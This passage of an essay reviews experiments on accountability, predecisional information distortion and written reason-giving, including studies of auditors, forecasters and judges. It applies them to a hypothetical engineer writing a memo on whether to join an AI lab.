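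Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, tested whether accountability helps here too, with people who make such decisions at work. The participants were 90 auditors from KPMG, tested during a training session, and 76 salespeople from a large pharmaceutical company, tested during a quarterly meeting.

Each person made three decisions. One came from their own job. The auditors decided which of two client companies to put first, and the salespeople decided which of two doctors to visit on a short trip. For the other two decisions, everyone chose between two restaurants for a business dinner and between two dry cleaners. Some participants expected to account for their decisions in something like a review by a supervisor.

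Both groups distorted the information substantially, and nearly as much in decisions from their own work as in the others. The auditors distorted it less than the salespeople did. Accountability reduced the distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors, who seemed to behave as if someone would always check their work. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), a summary from the society that published the study, adds that the researchers chose auditors partly because a biased audit can bring legal liability, and salespeople because conviction helps them sell.

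This is the most direct test of whether accountability stops people from favouring the leading option, and the result is weak. A supervisor's review may not meet all the conditions under which accountability works best, though, so a better reader might have had more effect. The researchers also warn that a supervisor who knows less about the matter than the subordinate may be unable to spot the distortion. Ruth's colleague would be in that position, since he can question what she wrote but wasn't in the interviews.

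Other obvious remedies have worked poorly. DeKay reports that the distortion persists even when researchers pay people to be accurate. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment in which Carlson and Russo showed 248 students a 20-minute court video telling jurors not to reach hasty conclusions. The students still interpreted the evidence as favouring whichever side they were leaning towards.

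The effect can be large. According to DeKay, changing the order in which people see the same facts typically shifts the share who choose a given option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Researchers have found the distortion in employment decisions as well as in choices between apartments and backpacks. It can be harmless, or even save time, when the first information is reliable, such as a recommendation from a friend with similar taste in films. For somebody considering an AI lab, the first information is often a flattering message from a recruiter. (In other circles it is an essay on why the labs are a menace, and then the distortion works against the job.)

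DeKay describes one remedy that did work. Before people began to choose, Carlson and Pearo had them study the features that differed between the options and the levels each feature could take. This eliminated the distortion, probably because people had settled what each feature was worth before they had a favourite to protect. The choice in that study was much simpler than a career move, but the method is easy to copy. Before her first interview, Ruth could write that she will ask whether the security team can delay a release, that a yes with a recent example would count strongly for the job, and that a vague answer would count against it. If the answer is vague and she finds herself excusing it, she will have to justify departing from what she wrote.

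### The stages of a job move

People who change jobs commit gradually, giving up a little freedom at each stage, sometimes privately and sometimes in front of others. Nobody seems to have measured how commitment builds across these stages, so the table below is an attempt to apply the experiments to them. The order of the stages varies, and some people give notice before they have signed anything.

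| Stage | Private commitment | Public commitment | What a memo can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First talk | A first impression | None | Which questions to ask, whom else to ask, whether to apply |
| Application | Some hours of work, and a picture of oneself in the job | A written case for joining, sent to the lab | Whether to continue, and where else to apply |
| Interviews | Days of preparation, and perhaps a liking for the team | Repeated expressions of enthusiasm to the lab | What to find out before any offer |
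| Offer | A salary that now feels like something to lose | None beyond the lab | Whether to accept, in which role and on what terms |
| Telling friends | Relief at having settled it | A reputation for knowing one's own mind | The answer, at the price of some embarrassment |
| Signing | Plans that assume the job | A promise to the lab, and refusals sent to other employers | Whether to withdraw, and when to review the decision |
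| Giving notice | The loss of a fallback | A departure that the old employer and colleagues know about | The same, at a higher price |
| Starting | New habits, friends and income | Work done in the lab's name | Whether to stay, and which work to refuse |

Anyone who plans to write a memo should do it before the cover letter, which is a one-sided argument for taking the job, addressed to readers whose views the writer already knows. In the 1989 experiment, people's reasoning became simpler after they had ticked a few boxes that a stranger would see. Writing a page on why one has always wanted to work at the lab is surely a stronger commitment than ticking boxes, even if the writer thinks of it as a formality.

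Many people would naturally write out their reasons when they receive an offer, because the choice has become real and has a deadline. They are still free to decline, but by then they have probably spent weeks interpreting what they learned in the light of a growing preference. A memo at this stage can still change their decision, and it will help more if important evidence is still to come. An applicant could wait until after the offer to talk to a former employee. Before that conversation, they could find a reader for the memo and write down what would count as bad news.

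Telling friends has no legal weight, but it may do more than signing to settle the decision, depending largely on the wording. Someone who has said "I'm going to Anthropic" will have to explain a refusal, while they remain free to refuse if they have only said "I have an offer and I'm deciding by the 14th."

### Signs that the decision is already made

Asking oneself "have I already decided?" is unlikely to work. Russo, Meloy and Wilks observe that people seem unaware of the distortion as it happens and are therefore fully convinced that their choice is sound. It is better to look for evidence that somebody else could check.

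The memo needs to name a specific alternative, because "not joining" is too vague to compare with anything. The alternative could be staying in the present job for another year, or applying to a particular research institute by a particular date. If the memo describes the lab in detail and everything else in half a sentence, the writer has probably stopped considering everything else. Naming an alternative doesn't guarantee an even comparison, but having only one option doesn't protect a person from bias either. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) extended the research to people judging one thing on its own, and there too an early good impression can colour how they see later facts.

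A more telling sign is that the writer can't name any finding that would lead them to refuse. DeKay describes studies of risky choices, such as whether to evacuate after a warning that a dam might fail, in which people sometimes distorted the possible outcomes so much that one option looked better whatever the odds. Arguments about AI labs easily take this form. A writer can argue that a careful lab deserves support and that a careless one needs careful people inside. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but for someone who uses both, the lab's conduct no longer affects the choice.

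A person's questions also indicate whether they have already decided. Someone who is still deciding asks the lab who can stop a release, or what happened the last time a researcher objected to one, while someone who has decided asks about start dates and relocation. If the last five things a person learned about the lab all counted in its favour, either the lab is unusually good or the person has stopped weighing the evidence evenly.

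None of these signs is conclusive. An applicant might have little left to learn after thinking about the question for years and reaching a firm view for good reasons. Such an applicant should be able to say easily what those reasons were and what evidence would once have changed their mind.

### Writing after the decision

Somebody who finds these signs, or who has already accepted the job, can still write something useful. They should first date the page honestly and say that it comes after the decision. They should also look up what they wrote at the time, in emails or messages to friends, before relying on memory. In research that DeKay describes, people who had distorted information while choosing later misremembered it in the same direction.

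People who have made a commitment tend to assume they can't back out long before that is true. Someone who has accepted a job but not started it can work out what withdrawing would involve. It often means an unpleasant phone call and a few months of looking for other work, which is bad but minor compared with the harms and benefits the memo is supposed to weigh.

The most promising option for the late writer is to reopen the question on a fixed date, say six months after starting. Whether to stay is a separate decision from whether to join, and most of the evidence for it hasn't arrived yet, so the writer can still do what the murder-trial study supports and know about the reader before seeing the evidence. In the first week, they can choose someone outside the lab, promise that person a page on whether to stay, and write down what they expect to see if the lab is as careful as it claimed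 to be. The date should fall well before any large bonus or block of shares becomes theirs, since someone three weeks from a payment isn't in a good position to ask whether to leave.

The wording of the question will matter too. People who ask themselves "Was I right to join?" tend to defend the decision. It is easier for them to answer no to "Knowing what I know now, would I apply for this job today?" because they don't have to admit that they were foolish six months ago.

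## Choosing the readers and what they will judge

An applicant may have trouble finding a reader whose views on AI labs are hard to predict. A friend at the lab probably believes that good people should work there, and a critic of AI companies probably hopes the applicant will refuse. Readers on an online forum have more varied views, but regular users know which posts win approval. In all three cases the writer can tell which answer would please the readers, and this encourages the conformity that Tetlock and colleagues found.

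A reader's power over the writer matters too. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, summarise earlier research as showing that people adjust their views mainly towards audiences that control what happens to them. They also adjust less on subjects that matter to them personally, which is mildly reassuring for somebody thinking about their own career. But the point about control counts against some obvious readers, such as the hiring manager and the applicant's present boss. It may also count against a spouse who would share the doubled salary. (A spouse should of course have a say in the decision. They just aren't well placed to judge the reasoning.)

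### Readers also have views about good arguments

A writer who doesn't know a reader's opinion of AI labs may still know what that reader considers a good argument. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied this problem among people who worked in advertising.

Brown recruited account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies for a simulated meeting about draft advertisements. Each person judged 12 ads privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable people expected to be for their predictions.

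When held accountable, account and research staff, whose supervisors tend to prefer numbers, gave the research more weight, while creative staff, whose department prizes empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering," meaning that people rely more on the way of deciding that their own colleagues approve of.

Accountable staff were also more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, whereas accountability reduced overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's experiment. More encouragingly, Brown found that accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative, so they had evidently looked at it closely. But Brown concluded that accountability works quite differently among managers than laboratory studies suggest.

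One simulated meeting can't settle that, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the student experiments to people with careers. They already know what their profession respects, and they may simply do more of it when asked to justify themselves.

Ruth can't predict her former colleague's opinion of AI labs, but because they are both security engineers, she knows he'll respect a careful account of who might steal a model and how. She is therefore likely to write one. He is less likely to ask whether she would still raise objections after two years of working with people she likes, but a second reader from outside her profession might ask that first.

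### Approximating an unknown reader

The best-tested way to make up for a shortage of unpredictable readers is to write for people who disagree with one another. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) had participants read arguments about free trade that were either strong on both sides or strong on one side and weak on the other. Participants then expected to remain anonymous, to justify their views to a supporter of free trade, or to justify them to both a supporter and an opponent.

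The most complex thinking came from people who had read strong arguments on both sides and expected to face a reader from each. So two readers who disagree can help, and will probably help more if the writer first studies the best case each could make. Before she writes, Ruth could ask a critic of the labs and a friend who works at one which opposing argument each finds hardest to dismiss.

The same experiment also showed a drawback. People tried to escape the task by putting it off, passing the decision to somebody else or leaving the situation, and they would go to more trouble to avoid two opposed readers than the task might seem to deserve. An applicant can escape in similar ways, for example by repeatedly asking the lab for extensions or deciding that the memo isn't necessary. A fixed date for handing over the memo would make this harder. The applicant should promise to deliver a decision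 along with the reasons, since a memo that ends in "I remain torn" is also a way to avoid deciding.

Sedikides and colleagues also suggest that when readers are divided and one is sure to approve, the writer may feel free to exaggerate. They didn't test this, but proposed it as a question for future research. It is probably a bigger problem on a forum, where a writer can address the friendlier half and ignore the rest, than with two people who will both reply.

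Ruth could also ask a friend to find a reader who knows something about AI, has no connection with the lab and is willing to read two pages. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real decision, but it is close to the 1989 experiment, in which the researchers supplied the listener. The friend's own views could undermine it, because if the friend despises AI labs, Ruth will assume that the reader does too.

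The advice to ask a familiar reader to keep quiet, as Ruth should have done with her colleague, is partly extrapolation. Experiments have tested readers whose views the writer doesn't know, but apparently not familiar people who go silent for a month. According to Sedikides and colleagues, people shift towards an audience's views whether they know those views or can only guess them. Staying quiet can therefore keep a colleague's views unknown if the colleague has never discussed the subject, but not those of an old friend who has complained about AI companies for years.

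The writer could also withhold the conclusion at first. In a forecasting study described below, the people who rated written explanations didn't see the forecasts that went with them. Ruth could send the body of her memo first and her decision a few days later, so that her readers assess her reasons before they know what she decided. Her leaning would probably show anyway, and no experiment has tested whether this changes how people write. But it takes little effort, and it makes it harder for readers to approve of weak reasoning because they like the conclusion.

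For most applicants, I would expect two readers who disagree, at least one of them from another profession, to be the most practical choice.

### Claims about oneself

Many reasons for joining a lab depend on what the applicant thinks of themselves, such as "I would do this job better than the next candidate", "I would speak up if something went wrong" and "I wouldn't let the money influence me". Most people rate themselves a little above average on qualities they care about, so these claims need more checking than those about the lab.

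Sedikides and colleagues tested in four experiments whether accountability makes people less generous to themselves. In the first, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded their own essays on qualities such as clarity and logic. Some expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with a prize-winning graduate student, while the others believed their grades were anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 9, the accountable students' grades averaged 6.31 and the others' averaged 6.82, a small difference that barely reached statistical significance.

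The second experiment, with 82 students, tested whether the reader's standing explained the effect. For half of them, Chris Becker was a pupil at the local high school instead of a graduate student. The students graded themselves somewhat lower for the graduate student than for the pupil, but accountability lowered the grades with either reader. Accountable students gave themselves an average of 7.71, and the rest 9.43, this time on an 11-point scale. An applicant therefore doesn't need an eminent reader.

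The other two experiments tested which part of accountability caused the effect. Giving reasons had little effect unless the reader would know who had given them. Among 150 students, those who had to justify their grades under their own names gave themselves 7.21 on average. Those who had to justify them anonymously, in writing, gave themselves 7.94, which was not significantly different from the 8.27 of students who didn't have to justify anything.

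In the last experiment, with 115 students, the researchers described Chris Becker either as very judgmental or as someone who would form no impression. Accountable students rated themselves 6.37 when they expected a judgmental reader and 7.78 when they didn't. Students who expected a judgmental reader also reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers.

So the memo should carry the writer's name and go to somebody who will assess it. A kind friend who will reliably say "you'd be wonderful" resembles the relaxed Chris Becker. When the students expected to answer to him, their grades were about as high as when they answered to nobody. Ruth could ask her colleague to pick the most flattering sentence about her in the memo and tell her what evidence he has seen for it. If she writes that she would object to a careless release, he might remember whether she ever objected to anything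 when they worked together.

The researchers didn't compare the grades students gave their own essays with anyone else's grades, so lower grades weren't necessarily more accurate. They also couldn't tell whether students had really lowered their opinion of their essays or just wanted to avoid sounding conceited. A harsh reader could lead a modest applicant to underrate themselves and turn down a job they would have done well. That applicant would do better to ask for evidence both for and against their ability to do the job.

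### Judging the reasoning or the result

Readers also need to know what they are judging. Under process accountability, they judge how a person reached a decision, and might ask Ruth whether she had considered staying in her present job. Under outcome accountability, they judge how the decision turned out, so they would wait a few years and ask whether joining had done any good.

Sluga's doctoral dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, cites a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which people estimated probabilities more accurately under process accountability than under outcome accountability. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without guidance. Most later comparisons that Sluga reviews also favour process accountability, across tasks from negotiation to auditing.

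It is less clear why process accountability would help. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that people under outcome accountability might be more stressed because so much is outside their control. Sluga found only one study that measured stress, and its participants were about equally stressed under both kinds of accountability. The best-supported explanation is that people think more deliberately when they must describe their reasoning, though the evidence for this is mixed too.

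The advantage may also depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several pieces of information. Process accountability consistently improved judgment in simple tasks, where people could weigh each piece separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depended on the others.

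Choosing an AI lab looks more like the complex kind of decision. A security team's right to delay a release is worth a lot if the chief executive respects it and almost nothing if the chief executive can overrule it on the day, so Ruth can't score the two facts separately and add them up.

Sluga also notes that hardly anyone had independently repeated the experiments comparing the two standards. When Sluga repeated part of the work by de Langhe and colleagues, the advantage for process was about half its original size and the statistical evidence was equivocal. Another experiment is reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, whose title states the result. Together with the pooled analysis of nine experiments, which found no overall difference, these results make the case for process much weaker than the early studies suggested.

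### The forecasting tournament

The largest comparison of the two standards, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang et al., 2017), covered 1,850 people who forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

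Everyone first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three standards:

- Under outcome accountability, only the accuracy of the forecasts counted.
- Under process accountability, half of the score came from other trained forecasters, about 11 on average, who rated each written explanation without seeing the forecast. The other half came from signs of diligence, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited.
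- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

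| Standard | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Share of readings that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, but the gap was modest. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.28 corresponds to giving the right answer about a 63% chance, and 0.33 to giving it about 59%. Individual forecasters under the two standards were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, which suggests that its members were learning from their results.

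People under process accountability wrote more useful explanations. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading them, and about 85% of the changes moved the reader closer to the truth, whichever group had written the explanation.

The hybrid group was more accurate than the process group and wrote more persuasive explanations than the outcome group. Its individual members were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes alone, so they seem to have explained their reasoning more clearly without losing much accuracy.

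The study also included people who answered to nobody. Their forecasts scored 0.41 on average, against 0.28 for the outcome group. But Chang and colleagues had recruited them separately and gave them neither training nor feedback, so the difference can't be attributed to accountability alone.

The finding about explanations applies best to an applicant, because readers who can follow a memo have a better chance of finding any mistake in it. These results don't mean that an applicant should ask to be judged on outcomes. The forecasters had more than 130 chances to learn whether they were right, and the answers were always clear, whereas an applicant might make this kind of decision twice in a lifetime.

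### Why a career choice is hard to judge by its outcome

Tetlock and Mellers list the usual objections to judging intelligence analysts by the accuracy of their forecasts, and several are stronger when applied to a career.

Suppose Ruth joins the lab and three years later nobody there has discovered a stolen model. Her work may have prevented a theft, nobody may have tried, or a thief may have succeeded unnoticed. If she did prevent a theft, her success makes the original danger look exaggerated. Tetlock and Mellers call this a self-negating prophecy, in which people act on a sound warning and so make it look wrong.

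She also can't see what would have happened if she had declined, and most of what she wants to know depends on comparing that with what happens after she joins. Another engineer would have taken the job and done it better or worse, and the lab might have released its models a month later.

Judging the decision by its outcome works even less well when the possible harm is a rare disaster. If her work added a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, her choice would look harmless 999 times out of 1,000. A reader who waited to see how things turned out would nearly always approve, and would learn almost nothing about whether she had been right to take the risk.

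Being judged on the result may also affect whether Ruth stays. In a 1992 experiment that Sluga describes, Simonson and Staw found that people accountable for outcomes put more resources into a failing project than people accountable for process. A later attempt to replicate this failed, so the finding deserves only modest weight. Still, if Ruth's friends will judge her on whether joining was a success, she has a reason to keep saying it was.

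For these reasons, process is the better main standard for judging a memo, even though the experiments supporting it are shaky. A reader can examine the reasoning while the writer can still change the decision.

### Forecasts a reader can check

The memo can still add some outcome accountability by including a few predictions that will turn out clearly right or wrong, each with a probability and a date. Readers can use the results to judge whether the writer understood the lab, though not whether joining was a good idea.

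Ruth might write that there is a 70% chance the lab will let her speak to a former member of the security team before the offer expires. Her Brier score for this forecast would be 0.18 if the lab agrees and 0.98 if it refuses. More usefully, she would learn from a refusal, before she decides, that the lab is less open than she thought. She might add a 40% chance that the lab will publish the results of an outside security audit by December. She can check this forecast whether or not she takes the job, so she doesn't need to know what would have happened had she chosen differently.

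Putting a number on a belief also gives a reader something to question. "The lab takes security seriously" is hard to dispute. If Ruth says there's a 90% chance that the security team will have grown by the end of the year, her colleague can ask why it isn't 60%.

Nobody seems to have tested whether adding forecasts to a memo improves a career decision. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that one round of feedback can substantially improve how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Five or six forecasts will give Ruth much less feedback than a training exercise would, and are far too few to show whether she is a good forecaster.

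People can also game forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services they hadn't yet received, at a cost to the company. An applicant could similarly predict only what is nearly certain, or explain afterwards that a failed prediction was right except for the timing. The reader could prevent some of this by choosing two of the questions, agreeing on the exact wording with the applicant and scoring the predictions.

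### When the process becomes a ritual

Judging the process can also go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers report that supporters of outcome accountability worry that process rules can turn into bureaucratic rituals and mutual backscratching. People then try to look rigorous to put off awkward questions, and spend effort impressing their superiors when they should be trying to understand the problem. Reviewers can also fail because they think too much like the author or fear someone senior.

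This could easily happen to decision memos. If they became customary among people joining AI labs, applicants would learn that a respectable memo lists objections, admits some uncertainty and mentions the salary. They would exchange memos with friends who were also applying, and they would call each other's memos thoughtful. Hardly anyone would turn down a job because of the doubts they had written down.

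In all three groups in the tournament, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were also more accurate. Yet the group rewarded for good process had the least accurate forecasts. People who write careful memos may likewise choose well because they are careful, rather than because they wrote the memo.

A checklist can still help if the reader uses it to ask questions. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce the standards that US intelligence agencies set for their analysts, and several would suit a memo. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from their earlier view. If a reader asked Ruth how good her sources were, her answer would quickly show how much of her evidence came from the lab.

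Her readers should also ask her a question that isn't on any list and that she doesn't know in advance. They could ask which paragraph she would cut if she had decided the other way, or what she changed after hearing their last objection. If she has changed nothing after two rounds of comments, either her first draft was very good or she was never willing to revise it.

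## Whether writing out reasons improves a decision

If a decision memo helps only because somebody will read it, Ruth doesn't need to write one. She could instead tell her former colleague that she will explain her choice over lunch, and think hard about what he might ask. If only the writing helps, she could write the memo without showing it to him.

The accountability experiments don't settle whether writing out reasons improves a decision. Everyone in the 1989 experiment wrote down their thoughts, so we can't tell from it what effect the writing had. Better evidence comes from research on judges, who have long believed that having to write an opinion keeps them honest. They say a ruling "won't write" when it seemed right at first but they find they can't justify it on paper.

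Liu's *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thought reasoning that seems sound in the head may look "half-baked when written down", partly because writers reread their words and wonder how an audience would react. If so, the effect of writing is hard to separate completely from the effect of having readers, since people can imagine a reader even when they write privately.

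### Judges who wrote before ruling

Liu tested the judges' belief on serving judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, who were attending courses at a training college.

In one experiment, judges read about a poor man who hit somebody with his motorcycle while taking his wife, who was about to give birth, to hospital. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the rider could easily repay. The law called for full compensation, but the rider's circumstances made it tempting to order less. All the judges gave a ruling and written reasons, but 37 had to write their reasons first and 44 ruled first. About 65% of those who wrote first ordered full compensation, compared with about 32% of those who ruled first. Those who wrote first were also less confident in their rulings (56% against 69%).

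That is a large difference for a change in the order of two web pages, and it fits the earlier evidence on timing. But both groups wrote, so the result shows the value of writing early, not whether writing is better than not writing. Following the law also isn't the same as deciding well, and some people would prefer the lenient ruling.

Liu's later experiment, with 145 judges, included some who wrote nothing. The judges read about a woman who was robbed in her car by three men. They fled on a motorcycle, and she chased them and knocked them down. One died. The judges decided whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or gone too far, and what sentence to give. About half also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which another trial would deal with. The bribe was irrelevant to self-defence, so if it made sentences longer, the likely reason was that judges disliked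 her.

Some judges ruled straight away. Others first had to write down what might justify each of the two verdicts. A third group had to wait a minute before ruling, and Liu suggested they use the time to reread the case and think.

| Before ruling | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing required | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 71.6% |
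| Wrote reasons for both verdicts | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 64.4% |
| Waited one minute | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 65.7% |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges ruled straight away, and only about four months when they wrote first.

Liu also checked whether writing made judges treat all defendants alike. In a second case, about a waiter who stole cash from his co-workers, some judges learned that he had recently served a sentence for theft. Chinese law requires harsher sentences for repeat offenders. The earlier conviction added roughly a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote out their reasons first, so writing seems to have reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one.

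The robbery experiment's results are promising, but a larger study could easily overturn them, because each combination of case and procedure had only 20 to 27 judges. The reduction in bias from writing was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the reduction from waiting fell just short of that. The verdicts also showed no clear pattern. With the bribe, the conviction rate was about 15 percentage points higher among judges who ruled at once, 14 points higher among those who waited, and 3 points lower among those who wrote, but chance could explain any of these differences.

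### What a minute's pause suggests

Pausing seems to have worked about as well as writing. Liu's explanation is that writing works mainly by making people stop and think, and the times fit this. Judges who ruled straight away took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote took 322. The writers' extra time over those who waited brought no visible improvement in the sentences they imposed. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of this research, also reports that a forced pause had a similar effect to writing. With groups this small, though, writing could have a real advantage that the experiment missed.

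Even if a minute's thought is enough, a memo may still help Ruth, who has a month. The judges spent their minute on the case in front of them with nothing else to do, whereas Ruth could easily spend her month half-worrying about the job on the train. For her, the main use of writing may be that it's hard to write a page about a decision without thinking about it for an hour. An applicant who hates writing might get much of the benefit by sitting down with their notes for an hour and promising not to answer the recruiter until the next day.

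It also follows that finishing a memo deserves little credit in itself, because someone can fill two pages quickly without stopping to think, and careful thought doesn't require writing anything.

This research doesn't quite test a memo that no one else will read, because Liu's judges knew that a researcher would see what they typed. It does suggest that people can benefit from writing out their reasons even when the reader isn't someone they know or respect.

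### Explaining a view and testing it

Writing out reasons can also have no effect. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023), 4,679 supporters of the two main American parties said whether they favoured a bill to improve highways. The researchers told some that their own party supported the bill and others that the opposing party did. When people answered straight away, support was 29.7 percentage points higher among those told that their own party supported it.

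Some participants explained their attitude to the bill in a few sentences before answering. The party label influenced them almost exactly as much as it influenced the others.

Others had to attempt a cost-benefit analysis. They said how many dollars shortening one trip by half an hour was worth to them, multiplied that by the 10 billion trips the bill would affect, and subtracted the $15 billion cost. They were free to ignore the answer. Among these participants, the effect of the party label fell by about a third, to 18.8 points, which is still large. Writing an explanation as well brought no further improvement.

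Many participants calculated badly. Chen and Libgober sorted the calculations by internal consistency, and the inconsistent ones seem to have reduced partisanship at least as much as the consistent ones. So the benefit probably came from having to think about what the bill would do and how much that was worth. People who only had to explain themselves could give a vague but plausible reason for the answer they already preferred.

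"The lab takes safety seriously and I want to help" is a plausible but vague reason. If Ruth tries to estimate how many weeks her work might bring a release forward, she will have to think about releases, even though her estimate will probably be wrong.

Explaining a view in words may do more than calculation to make people consider the size of a benefit, which they often ignore. Participants were about equally keen on a crop insurance scheme whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Explaining their view widened the difference in enthusiasm by about 10 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Calculating widened it by about 5 points, which could easily be chance, and seemed to help only people whose sums made sense. An applicant who finds "I would reduce the risk" equally persuasive whether the reduction is large or tiny may therefore do better to write about it in sentences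 than to rely on a badly made spreadsheet.

The participants in this study were members of the public answering a survey, and their answers had no consequences. Still, an applicant's problem is more like partisanship than like dislike of a stranger in a court file. Partisans want a particular answer, and when their first thoughts don't support it, they can think harder until they find something that does. Merely prompting them to think may give them more time to do this.

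### Reasons for both sides

Writing may have helped in one study and not the other because Liu's judges had to say what could justify each verdict, while the people who explained their view of the highway bill could write entirely in favour of that view.

Two of Liu's results also suggest this. In the robbery case, judges who wrote reasons for both verdicts were 7 points less confident than those who ruled straight away. In the theft case, judges who had to explain why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate were about 6 points more confident than judges who wrote nothing, although that difference was significant only at the 10% level. Liu attributes the contrast to the bribe, which gave judges in the robbery case an emotion to struggle against, but the different instructions could also explain it.

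Research on negotiation supports looking for the weak points in one's own position. In a series of experiments in the 1990s, students played one side in a legal dispute. After half an hour's preparation, they tended to overrate their case, which made it harder to settle. Babcock and colleagues found in 1997 that asking students to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating removed both the bias and the deadlock. This is encouraging for applicants, because someone with an offer, like the students, has a side they want to win.

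Writing reasons down may not matter much if one talks them through instead. Liu describes an experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues in which car experts' estimates of a car's value tended to drift towards a price somebody had mentioned. The price influenced them less when the researchers got them to talk about why it might be wrong. Ruth's lunch with her colleague could help in the same way, provided that they spend it discussing the case against her preferred answer.

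Asking for reasons on both sides doesn't reliably work, though. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2017), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges. They described a witness to an assault who had recently been in prison for weapons offences, and asked how much this counted against his credibility. Some of the judges first had to give reasons why it would matter and why it wouldn't.

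Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 79% of those who gave reasons said that the conviction was irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who didn't. Seven of the 143 who gave no reasons thought it clearly or strongly damaging, while none of the 96 who gave reasons did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that giving reasons helped, which they regard as weak evidence. Giving reasons showed no benefit among the 372 lay judges.

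Most of these judges dismissed the conviction without any help, so they had little bias to remove, and the study can't show what the exercise would do for somebody with a strong leaning. The replies are also hard to compare, since fewer professional judges returned the longer questionnaire, perhaps because they were busy, and the researchers left out anyone who had skipped the reasons. Even so, with 239 professional judges, a large effect on them would probably have been visible.

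An applicant should probably write the case against their preferred option as well as an explanation of it, but should not assume that doing so has removed the bias.

### Readers without writing

There is less evidence about readers alone, partly because people who expect to justify themselves usually write something in the experiment too.

Chen and Libgober mention a 2014 study by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook on attitudes to an American energy law. The researchers urged some people to judge the law even-handedly and told them that they would have to justify their judgment. Party endorsements then influenced those people substantially less. Since writing a few sentences about the highway bill had no effect, this result suggests that expecting to justify a view may help more than explaining it on a form. But the request to be even-handed may explain part of the reduction.

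Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock found in 1998 that people who had to give reasons for a judgment were less influenced by irrelevant emotion. According to Liu, they attributed this to a stronger sense of accountability, not to putting reasons into words.

In a further experiment, which 52 judges completed, Liu told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their rulings in class. This made no difference to their decisions. The rulings were anonymous, so the judges had no personal reputation to protect. Liu suggests that the prospect of discussion may have been too weak to affect them, or that publicity may work less well than the other measures, but draws no conclusion. Sedikides and colleagues had similar results when students justified their grades anonymously. Ruth's colleague will know who wrote the memo, so neither result is much evidence about him. Together, the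 results are weak evidence against expecting to think better by posting one's reasons under a pseudonym.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Having to write reasons may also favour the considerations that look good on paper.

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four experiments on this, using cases where the formal rule leads to a result that seems unfair. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering analysis later. *Judicial Decision Making*, a short account of Katz's research, reports that judges who justified their decisions in writing tended to keep more closely to legal norms and to rely less on their own sense of fairness. This is apparently the outcome of the four experiments.

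The motorcycle case had the same result. Writing may have helped those judges resist a sentimental impulse, or it may have led them to discount a good reason for mercy because no statute mentioned it. Following the rules is also not a sure sign of careful thought. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judging, describes one in which law students followed the law more often when they were short of time.

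A pull towards the formal rules may not be a problem for judges, since people expect courts to apply the law. Applicants have no such rules, and the nearest equivalent is probably the arguments that people in their own circle take seriously. A security engineer like Ruth will find it much easier to write about model theft than about the way an interviewer laughed when Ruth asked who could stop a release. The laugh may be better evidence, so she should put it in the memo even if she can only say that it bothered her.

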